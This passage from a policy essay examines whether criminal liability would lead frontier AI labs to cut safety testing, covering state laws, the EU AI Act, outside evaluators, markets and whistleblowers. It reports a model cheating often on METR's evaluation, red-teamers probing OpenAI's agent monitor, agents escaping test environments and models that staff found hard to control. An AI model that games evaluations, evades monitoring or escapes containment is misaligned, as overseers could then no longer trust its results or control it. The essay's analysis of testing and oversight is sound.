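The broadest promise came on 29 September 2026, when the leaders of several technology companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess whether those controls work, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The companies also promised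 protections against AI gaining unintended access to other systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). None of this gives anyone the power to penalise a company that leaves.

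The accord's board committees could still change who knows about a danger. If an auditor reports that a lab's hacking tests are too weak, named directors will have read the report and could not later claim ignorance. Directors who feared prosecution might demand better tests, or they might choose an auditor with a narrow brief. Because the accord is about controls, a lab could also satisfy an auditor by running a few tests in a very orderly way.

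Voluntary arrangements sometimes become law. NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014, and by 2017 federal agencies had to use it. Liu adds that Ohio and several other states later gave companies a defence against data breach lawsuits if their security met such standards. A similar defence for labs that let outsiders test their models would give them a legal reason to keep allowing it. But the Obama administration's voluntary privacy principles of 2012 never became law, and the AI accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into legislation over time.

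### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that follow the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws' main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says the three laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It defends this approach by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

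The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes close to imposing a duty to test. It requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A lab that promised a hacking test in its framework and then skipped it would break the law.

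But the lab could first change the framework. It would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the change would at least be visible. Suppose a lab has promised to study whether its model helps novices make a pathogen, and its lawyers dislike what the study might prove. The lab could replace the study with a written exam for the model and truthfully explain that an exam is cheaper and easier to repeat. It could face a penalty for misleading the public if it gave a false reason, but the act doesn't let the attorney general reject a true reason because it is a poor one.

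The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A criminal's use of a model to disable one hospital's records would fall outside it because the damage is too small and a person is directing the attack. So these laws do little to protect tests of how much a model helps a human hacker. They do more to protect tests of how much it helps with biological weapons, the tests that Meta's record suggests lawyers would find easiest to block.

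The fines under state AI laws are small. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois law allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the worked example, testing costs a lab $4.5 million on average if it faces the full criminal penalty for harm after a positive test. The lab would be better off skipping the test even if it were sure to be fined $3 million. If the criminal law did not penalise knowledge, testing would cost $2.5 million, and a sure $3 million fine would be enough to make testing the better choice.

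A fine is also far from certain without outside checks on the lab. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without outside verification, California may enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. Singer and Phillips-Robins are more hopeful in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), presenting SB 53 as a blueprint for producing evidence about AI. Singer was also the lead writer of the Carnegie Endowment's 2026 report on the law, where Ziosi and the other contributors say California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

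Illinois has gone further by requiring an annual outside audit from January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York only ask a lab to describe how it uses outsiders, and let the lab decide what to commit to. The Illinois auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published. But the auditor checks whether the lab complied with the law and doesn't have to test the model. An auditor should therefore notice if the lab never ran a test it had promised, but would have little basis for objecting to a weak test that the lab's framework allowed.

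The European Union's AI Act is the clearest exception because it directly requires testing. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by running and documenting adversarial tests. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. Even a 1% chance of that fine would have an expected cost of $6 million, which is more than the test costs in the worked example.

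The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Europe named 60 such experts in June, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A lab selling its model in Europe could not lawfully refuse them access, but it could keep the model out of Europe.

A vague duty lets a nervous lab do the minimum, and the EU AI Act's rule on reporting serious incidents is an example. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says the rule depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. A lab's lawyers could read the duty to test just as narrowly,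 and the lab could then run an evaluation that meets the standard but reveals little.

| Arrangement | Status | Must the lab test? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | No, but it gives a federal agency access | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | No, but it offers a federal review before release | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | No, but it gives the institute access | None |
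| White House accord | Voluntary | No, but it promises controls and an outside audit | None |
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Only as its own framework says | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Only as its own framework says | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework and audit binding from January 2028 | Only as its own framework says, with an annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
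| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines since August 2026 | Yes | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Congress has not required any testing. Roll Call reports that a bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would make the Energy Department set up a programme to test advanced AI. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told senators in September that evaluations should be compulsory while a lab is developing a model and using it internally. Evaluators working inside the lab at that stage could notice if it dropped a planned test. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, which would leave the choice of tests to the labs.

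### What an outside evaluator sees and may publish

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of outside testing done with a lab's cooperation. The evaluation began with a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI then gave METR online access to the finished model, to a version without its usual guardrails, and to the model's raw written reasoning. The company also answered a questionnaire about the model and shared details of internal incidents.

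METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error, if those attempts were left out. METR trusted none of these numbers. It still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for improving AI, relying partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend.

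If OpenAI had stopped testing and left the job to METR, METR would have had weaker grounds for its conclusion, because it relied on OpenAI's own tests. An outside evaluator with a few weeks and only the access a lab grants can check the lab's tests much more easily than replace them.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before it could be published. The two sides had an informal understanding that this was to protect confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, though not one that rested only on public facts. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI controlled much of the evidence METR needed to justify its opinions, and a lab that was frightened enough could have used that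 power without breaking any promise to the public.

METR got better terms for a broader study. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information about how they monitored those models. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, describes separately negotiated agreements and a private report for each company. Each company approved which of its secrets METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report, which the companies saw in draft a week before publication but had no right to approve.

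Under the arrangement described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a company could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR would not tell anyone. The company could also remove details, and METR would mention the removal only if it thought the details mattered a great deal to its conclusions. METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with companies affected its judgement.

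Under those terms, a company afraid of prosecution could let METR test its model, read the private report and then drop out. It would know about any danger and could fix it, while readers of the public report would not know it had taken part. That is much better for safety than not testing. But the company would have a private report for prosecutors to find and no public record of having been open about the results.

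Labs have nevertheless kept inviting evaluators who criticise them. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI that automates AI research, and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had earlier given METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic could have ended the arrangement after the May review, but METR published two more reviews of the company's risk reporting that autumn.

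OpenAI also continued to work with outside evaluators. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR announced this on 22 October, when OpenAI was already dealing with subpoenas and demands from state attorneys general. Like the autumn system cards, this is evidence about civil and political pressure more than about the threat of prison. Still, cautious lawyers would have had an obvious reason to stop the work, because the evaluators were looking for evidence that OpenAI could not supervise its own agents.

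METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access and computing credits. The Next Web reports that OpenAI provided about $400,000 in credits for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that the investigators used a model from the same family as the ones they were investigating. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million by August, so it could probably buy its own credits, but it would still depend on labs for access to unreleased models.

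METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations that METR did without the developer's involvement, all on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish their models for anyone to download. When a lab keeps a model on its own servers, an uninvited evaluator has roughly the same access as a customer. It can test the released product, but not what the model could do with the safeguards off, and it can start only after the public is already exposed to the model.

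It is doubtful that anyone else could take over the labs' testing. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as Illinois auditors at first, because financial auditors lack AI safety expertise and safety researchers often lack formal audit experience. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* concludes that the government must supply independent checks until a private market for them exists. California's SB 813 would have the state certify outside verifiers by January 2028. A companion bill, AB 1405, would bar unregistered auditors, and Virginia is studying its own licence, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

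### Whether a lab can send its knowledge elsewhere

Suppose the lab in the hospital case asks an outside evaluator to run its hacking test, hoping that the evaluator will have the dangerous knowledge instead. If the evaluator finds that the model can break into well-defended networks, the lab's legal position depends on what it lets the evaluator tell it.

Outsourcing the tests doesn't protect a lab if the evaluator sends it a full report. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs, including what they read in such a report. The prosecutor also gains an independent witness, whom a jury may believe more readily than the lab's engineers. But the report gives the lab the details it needs to fix the problem, and if the lab fixes it well, the evaluator can testify to that.

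The lab might ask for a phone call instead of a signed report. This would give executives some protection, because they could dispute exactly what the evaluator had said. But the people on the call would still know about the danger, and a prosecutor could question them under oath and ask the evaluator for its notes, transcripts and test logs. The engineers might also fix the wrong thing, as they might after an oral report from lawyers.

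The lab would be worse off if it asked for only a pass or fail. A fail would be enough to show that the lab knew about a serious risk, but wouldn't help it decide what to change.

Finally, the lab might refuse to hear the result. This comes closest to what the Meta whistleblowers allege about contractors holding reports of harm. Courts would apply the test for wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech v. SEB* in 2011. The defendant must have believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Refusing to open a report is certainly deliberate, but the prosecutor would also need evidence of what the lab suspected, such as an email from an engineer who expected the model to do well at hacking. Without that evidence, the refusal might prove only negligence.

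In the worked example, suppose the evaluator costs the lab $500,000 whether or not the lab reads the report. Reading it adds an average of $2 million for the fix and $2 million for the expected penalty. Refusing to read it leaves a dangerous model unfixed, which makes harm five times as likely. If courts always treated the refusal as knowledge of the danger, the expected penalty would therefore be $10 million. Refusing would save the lab money only if courts treated it as knowledge less than 40% of the time. A lab that had told its evaluator in writing not to send the results would be taking a considerable risk by relying on that.

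A lab that outsources a test and refuses to look at the results leaves a record of both the test and the refusal. Outsourcing therefore protects the lab less than never commissioning the test. The worry that labs will use outsiders to avoid learning about dangers makes most sense for a lab that encourages research it does not control, for example by giving university teams free credits and asking for nothing back. But if one of those teams finds a danger and publishes it, the lab will probably hear about it too.

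From 2028 the Illinois law will rule out most of these manoeuvres in its compliance audits. The auditor must produce a written report that describes any material departure from the law. The lab must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use plus five years. These terms do not apply to voluntary tests of a model, so a lab could still negotiate different ones with a private evaluator.

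Legal privilege may limit what evaluators learn more than outsourcing does. A lab that has its lawyers commission a hacking test risks losing the privilege if it shows the results to METR. Most federal appeals courts have held that showing privileged material to the government waives the privilege against everyone else too, so the lab's lawyers would have a reason to keep the results from CAISI as well. The lab would still be testing, but outside evaluators would have to work without the results. METR, for example, relied on OpenAI's scores to reach a conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol.

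### Subpoenas and charges against evaluators

Prosecutors can subpoena an outside evaluator much as they can subpoena a lab. A confidentiality agreement does not override a grand jury's demand for documents, and federal law recognises no special privilege for people who test AI models. The Illinois law exempts auditors' working papers from public records requests, which keeps journalists and competitors from getting them from the state, but a prosecutor can still subpoena them from the auditor.

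The evaluator may have little to hand over, however. Illinois lets a lab protect trade secrets and security by requiring auditors to work on its premises and forbidding them to copy or remove material. These precautions are sensible when the material describes how to attack a network, but they leave most of the evidence with the lab, so the evaluator's file might contain little beyond its own conclusions. Prosecutors could get CAISI's results from within the federal government, subject to any limits in the agreements. They would normally have to go through the British government to get the UK institute's files.

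Evaluators face little risk of charges just for finding a danger and keeping quiet about it. American law rarely makes it a crime to stay silent about someone else's offence. The federal crime of concealing a felony requires an active step to hide the felony, and releasing a dangerous model is not a felony. Slabe's proposed offence would not cover evaluators either, since it applies to companies that develop and deploy a system.

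Destroying evidence is more dangerous for an evaluator. The Transparency Coalition mentions the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning to AI auditors. Andersen had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing investigators by shredding Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its business. An AI evaluator that deleted transcripts to please a lab would take the same risk, and the lab might not be paying it.

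Evaluators face the greatest risk of charges when they run the agents themselves. The current hacking law would be as hard to use against them as against a lab. But under the Hawley–Murphy bill, as 葉 describes it, an evaluator would probably count as the agent's operator, and prosecutors could use the evaluator's knowledge of earlier break-ins against it. Irregular would find it hard to claim it didn't know what a badly isolated agent might do after the break-ins from its own test environments.

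Evaluators are also targets for theft because they have access to models with the safeguards off. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. If a thief gained access to a model without safeguards through an evaluator and used it in an attack, a court applying a negligence standard could examine the evaluator's security as well as the lab's.

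If a new law covered everyone who runs a dangerous agent, outside evaluators might give up hacking tests before the labs did. A frontier lab can pay for years of criminal defence, but a charge could shut down a non-profit evaluator even without a conviction. Evaluators also have less reason to take the risk, because they have no product that depends on the tests. Legislators could keep them testing by exempting those who isolate their tests properly and report what goes wrong. Otherwise, a lab that wanted a second opinion on its hacking results might struggle to find one.

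## Whether customers, reputation and staff would hold labs to testing

If a lab could not find an outside evaluator for its hacking tests, its customers, investors and employees could still punish careless work without going to court, by buying from a rival, selling their shares or resigning. But customers and investors mostly see what the lab shows them, so they may reward it for looking safe even if it has done little testing.

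### What customers pay for

In the hospital case, the victim had never bought the model. A bank choosing an AI agent wants to know whether it will leak account details or delete the wrong files, because the bank would bear the loss. The bank has much less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger break into someone else's network, and almost none to ask whether it could help a novice make a pathogen.

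Some customers want a model with a dangerous ability. A security firm, for example, buys a model to find flaws in its clients' systems, so a high hacking score helps the lab make the sale. This demand should keep some hacking tests going under almost any criminal law. But the lab can show the buyer the score without publishing it.

The largest customers could ask for much more. Anthropic gets a large part of its revenue from its distribution channels and a small number of customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft. It told investors that losing even one big customer could hurt the company (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). A customer of that size could insist on seeing test results before signing a contract, though the lab would probably supply them under a confidentiality agreement.

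Smaller buyers may settle for a certificate. Anthropic lists one for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The certificate is evidence of orderly procedures but doesn't measure how well a model can hack. A lab could probably drop its pathogen study and keep the certificate if it followed its own procedures in doing so.

Governments differ from most customers because they are also accountable for harm to the public. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that about two weeks after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in, technology companies were pitching safety ideas to the White House to keep their federal contracts. The companies acted quickly because they feared losing sales, but the measures they discussed were secret. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes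 a bipartisan Senate bill from October that would have the defense secretary create reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Those reports would also reach the Pentagon before anyone else.

The Pentagon has also used its buying power against a lab's safety rules. It designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors the dispute could make other customers delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A lab that depends on federal business has to satisfy whoever runs the department it sells to, and that person may not care whether the lab tests for dangerous capabilities.

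Sales in the third quarter of 2026 are weak evidence that buyers in general don't punish labs for careless testing. If they did, OpenAI should have lost ground, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter, although Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% to $16.8 billion. He blames the practical quality of Anthropic's models and problems with data retention, and notes that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. This is one commentator's reading of one quarter. Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins of its own that summer, so buyers who wanted to avoid labs with poorly contained tests had few alternatives.

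Better evidence would be a lab that lost contracts after releasing a model without a system card, which is how OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025. Outsiders could easily miss such a loss, because large customers rarely explain in public why they chose a supplier.

Insurers have a more direct interest in dangerous abilities than customers do, because they may have to pay for the damage. An insurer could refuse to cover a lab that didn't test, just as a fire insurer can refuse to cover a warehouse without sprinklers. But Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophe. An insurer that caps its payment at $500 million loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so its conditions will suit ordinary accidents better than engineered pathogens.

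### A reputation for safety

Anthropic tries to win business customers by emphasising its concern for safety. A lab that does this has more to lose by not publishing test results than a rival that never claimed to be careful, because its customers expect to see those results and will wonder why they can't.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 how strong this pressure can be. Suppose buyers know that every lab has tested its safeguards, and that the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If every lab kept its score secret, buyers would assume 50 for each, so the labs that scored above 50 would publish. Buyers would then assume that the silent labs averaged 25, and those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only the worst lab had any reason to stay silent.

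The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the pressure to disclose weakens when buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has a result. People expect a result from a test that a lab named in its safety framework or its last system card, but not from one the lab has only just thought of. Reputation therefore gives labs more reason to keep familiar tests in their system cards than to add new ones.

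A serious threat of prosecution would weaken the pressure further by giving every lab a respectable excuse not to publish its scores. A missing score looks bad when most labs publish theirs. But if lawyers across the industry advised against publishing, even a lab with a good score might withhold it, so readers could infer little about any one model from a missing score.

Publishing a bad result also brings bad publicity. Anthropic's August risk report drew the headlines *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) and *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web), the second about a practice that had gone on for eleven months. Anthropic had supplied the facts for both. A lab with the same problems and no risk report would have avoided the headlines unless someone leaked the story. Still, Anthropic published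 frank results again in November, so the embarrassment evidently didn't stop it.

A careless lab can also damage the reputation of careful ones. Ortutay reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation. A lab that pays for better tests therefore shares the benefit with its rivals.

Anthropic's share sale gave it another audience, investors, who can sue. In its October filing, 93 of the 335 pages (28%) described risks to investors, compared with about 15% of SpaceX's filing. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that talking about existential risk had few downsides for Anthropic and helped its brand, but that a prospectus is different because the company is legally liable for what it tells investors. Mowshowitz, however, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing so that it can sound like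 a normal company.

The threat of investor lawsuits gives a company good reason to disclose a danger it has already found. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over filings that described a security failure as a possibility after Google had discovered one. But a lab that never ran a test has no result to omit, so this pressure falls most heavily on labs that test for dangers.

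### Staff who speak up, and staff who leave

Employees can see when a lab skips a test, which customers and shareholders usually can't. The difficulty has been telling anyone outside.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, putting nearly $2 million in shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking and the risks that worried these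 employees did not involve breaking the law.

Since then, public resignations have become a strong form of pressure. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of caring more about beating each other than about safety. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was right (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Within days, three senators were working on a safety bill that the resignation had largely inspired, according to people who knew of the talks (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

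Coxon was objecting to the race between the labs, not to a particular test. Two researchers who left in February weren't objecting to a particular test either. Sharma left Anthropic after feeling constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2026). Management can't easily tell from departures like these which test would have kept someone from leaving.

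Resignations also remove the people who do the testing. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Fortune (2024) later reported that OpenAI had given its staff only nine days to test GPT-4o before launch.

Disputes over publishing have had even less effect. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, left in October 2024, saying it had become hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him. A year later the economic research team had a similar argument. Tom Cunningham left after complaining that the team was acting as the company's advocacy arm, and at least one other employee quit, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that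 the company had become wary of publishing work on job losses.

This research was about the economy, and nobody was threatening to prosecute OpenAI over it. If the accounts are right, the company became more guarded anyway, and Brundage's earlier departure didn't prevent that. But Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, an outside evaluator.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 legally protects some lab employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. Its definition of catastrophic is about as narrow as the one in Illinois, so a warning about an attack on one hospital's records would not qualify. The law also protects employees who report that a lab has violated SB 53. An employee who reports that the lab skipped a test promised in its safety framework may therefore be better protected than one who reports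 that the model is dangerous.

Late amendments narrowed the group of employees that California's law protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final version covers those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include someone who writes a hacking report, but perhaps not a programmer who hears about it from a colleague. The law also doesn't protect someone who takes the report to a newspaper, so it helps officials find out about a danger more than it helps the public.

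Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the danger breaks no law and falls short of a catastrophe. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill and added protection for contractors. Lawmakers were still fighting over other parts of that bill in mid-November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). A new Congress takes over in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*), and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses.

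A new crime could protect some employees even without these bills. If recklessly releasing a model became illegal, employees who reported it would be reporting lawbreaking, which ordinary whistleblower laws often cover. Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence would help less, because no crime would be committed until the harm occurred, and a useful warning has to come earlier.

Legal protection is also hard to enforce. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired the executive for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and coworkers will have noticed the timing whatever the real reason was.

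### An engineer with a dangerous result

Suppose an engineer at the lab tests a new model twelve days before its release, and in three of ten attempts it breaks into a simulated hospital network without help. The law makes it a crime for individuals as well as companies to release a model recklessly. The engineer could write a full report, or could mark the run as invalid because of a faulty setup and say nothing more.

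The numbers here are invented. As in the worked example, a dangerous model does harm 5% of the time without a fix and 1% of the time with one. After an attack, investigators always find a written report and question its author, who then has a 2% chance of facing charges. They find the mislabelled run only half the time, but whoever mislabelled it then has a 10% chance of facing charges, because the false label looks like a cover-up.

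| What happens | Chance that investigators question the engineer | Chance that prosecutors charge the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer reports and the lab fixes the model | 1% | 0.02% |
| The engineer reports and the lab releases it unfixed | 5% | 0.1% |
| The engineer mislabels the run | 2.5% | 0.25% |

An engineer who fears only prison should write the report, even if they expect the lab to ignore it. But writing it could make them a witness, who may face two years of interviews, a large legal bill and colleagues who blame them for the company's troubles. An engineer who mainly wanted to avoid that would report the result only if they thought the lab was more than 62.5% likely to fix the model. The threat of prosecution therefore encourages honest reports when a lab's staff trust management, but can discourage them otherwise.

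The engineer could have avoided both risks by never running the test. If the test was their own idea, nobody would have noticed that it wasn't run. Staff who fear becoming witnesses are therefore most likely to skip the tests that nobody asked them to run.

The engineer could draw conflicting lessons from past prosecutions of technical staff. James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, went to prison for helping to design software that cheated emissions tests, which is very different from reporting a danger. Mark Forkner's case is more worrying. Prosecutors charged Forkner, who had been Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, with deceiving regulators about the aircraft. They relied partly on a chat message in which he told a colleague he had unknowingly lied to regulators. A jury acquitted him in 2022. Prosecutors charged no senior executive, so a nervous engineer might conclude that a frank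 message puts its writer at more risk than anyone else.

The engineer couldn't rely on the lab's lawyers either, because their client is the lab. The Justice Department has long treated companies more leniently if they identify the individuals involved in a crime, so the lab might gain by handing over the engineer's messages. The lab could ease the engineer's fear of this by promising in advance to pay for an independent lawyer.

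Some engineers may not trust their management enough to write the report. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

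Reporters' sources are not a random sample, since people who trust their employer have less reason to call a journalist. But the article is evidence that labs were still running tests with alarming results, and that distrust led some people to speak up. Their anonymity suggests they feared some consequence, even though no prosecutor had charged anyone at a lab.

### Which pressures would survive a prosecution

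A lab would keep measuring whatever its customers pay for even if a prosecutor charged a rival's chief executive. Shareholders could still sue if the lab hid a known danger, and employees could still report a broken promise to California's attorney general. These pressures don't depend on management's good intentions, but few of them would make a lab run a pathogen study that no customer wants and that it hasn't promised in a framework.

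That study depends on managers who want to know the answer. They also decide how long testers get before a launch, whether an awkward result goes into the card, and whether the lab will pay for an engineer's lawyer. Managers who fear criminal charges could reduce testing time, disclosure and legal support without breaking a rule that an employee could report.

Mills reports that staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a lab did that, customers would put no pressure on it to test those models, and its own staff might be the only people able to object if it stopped testing them thoroughly.
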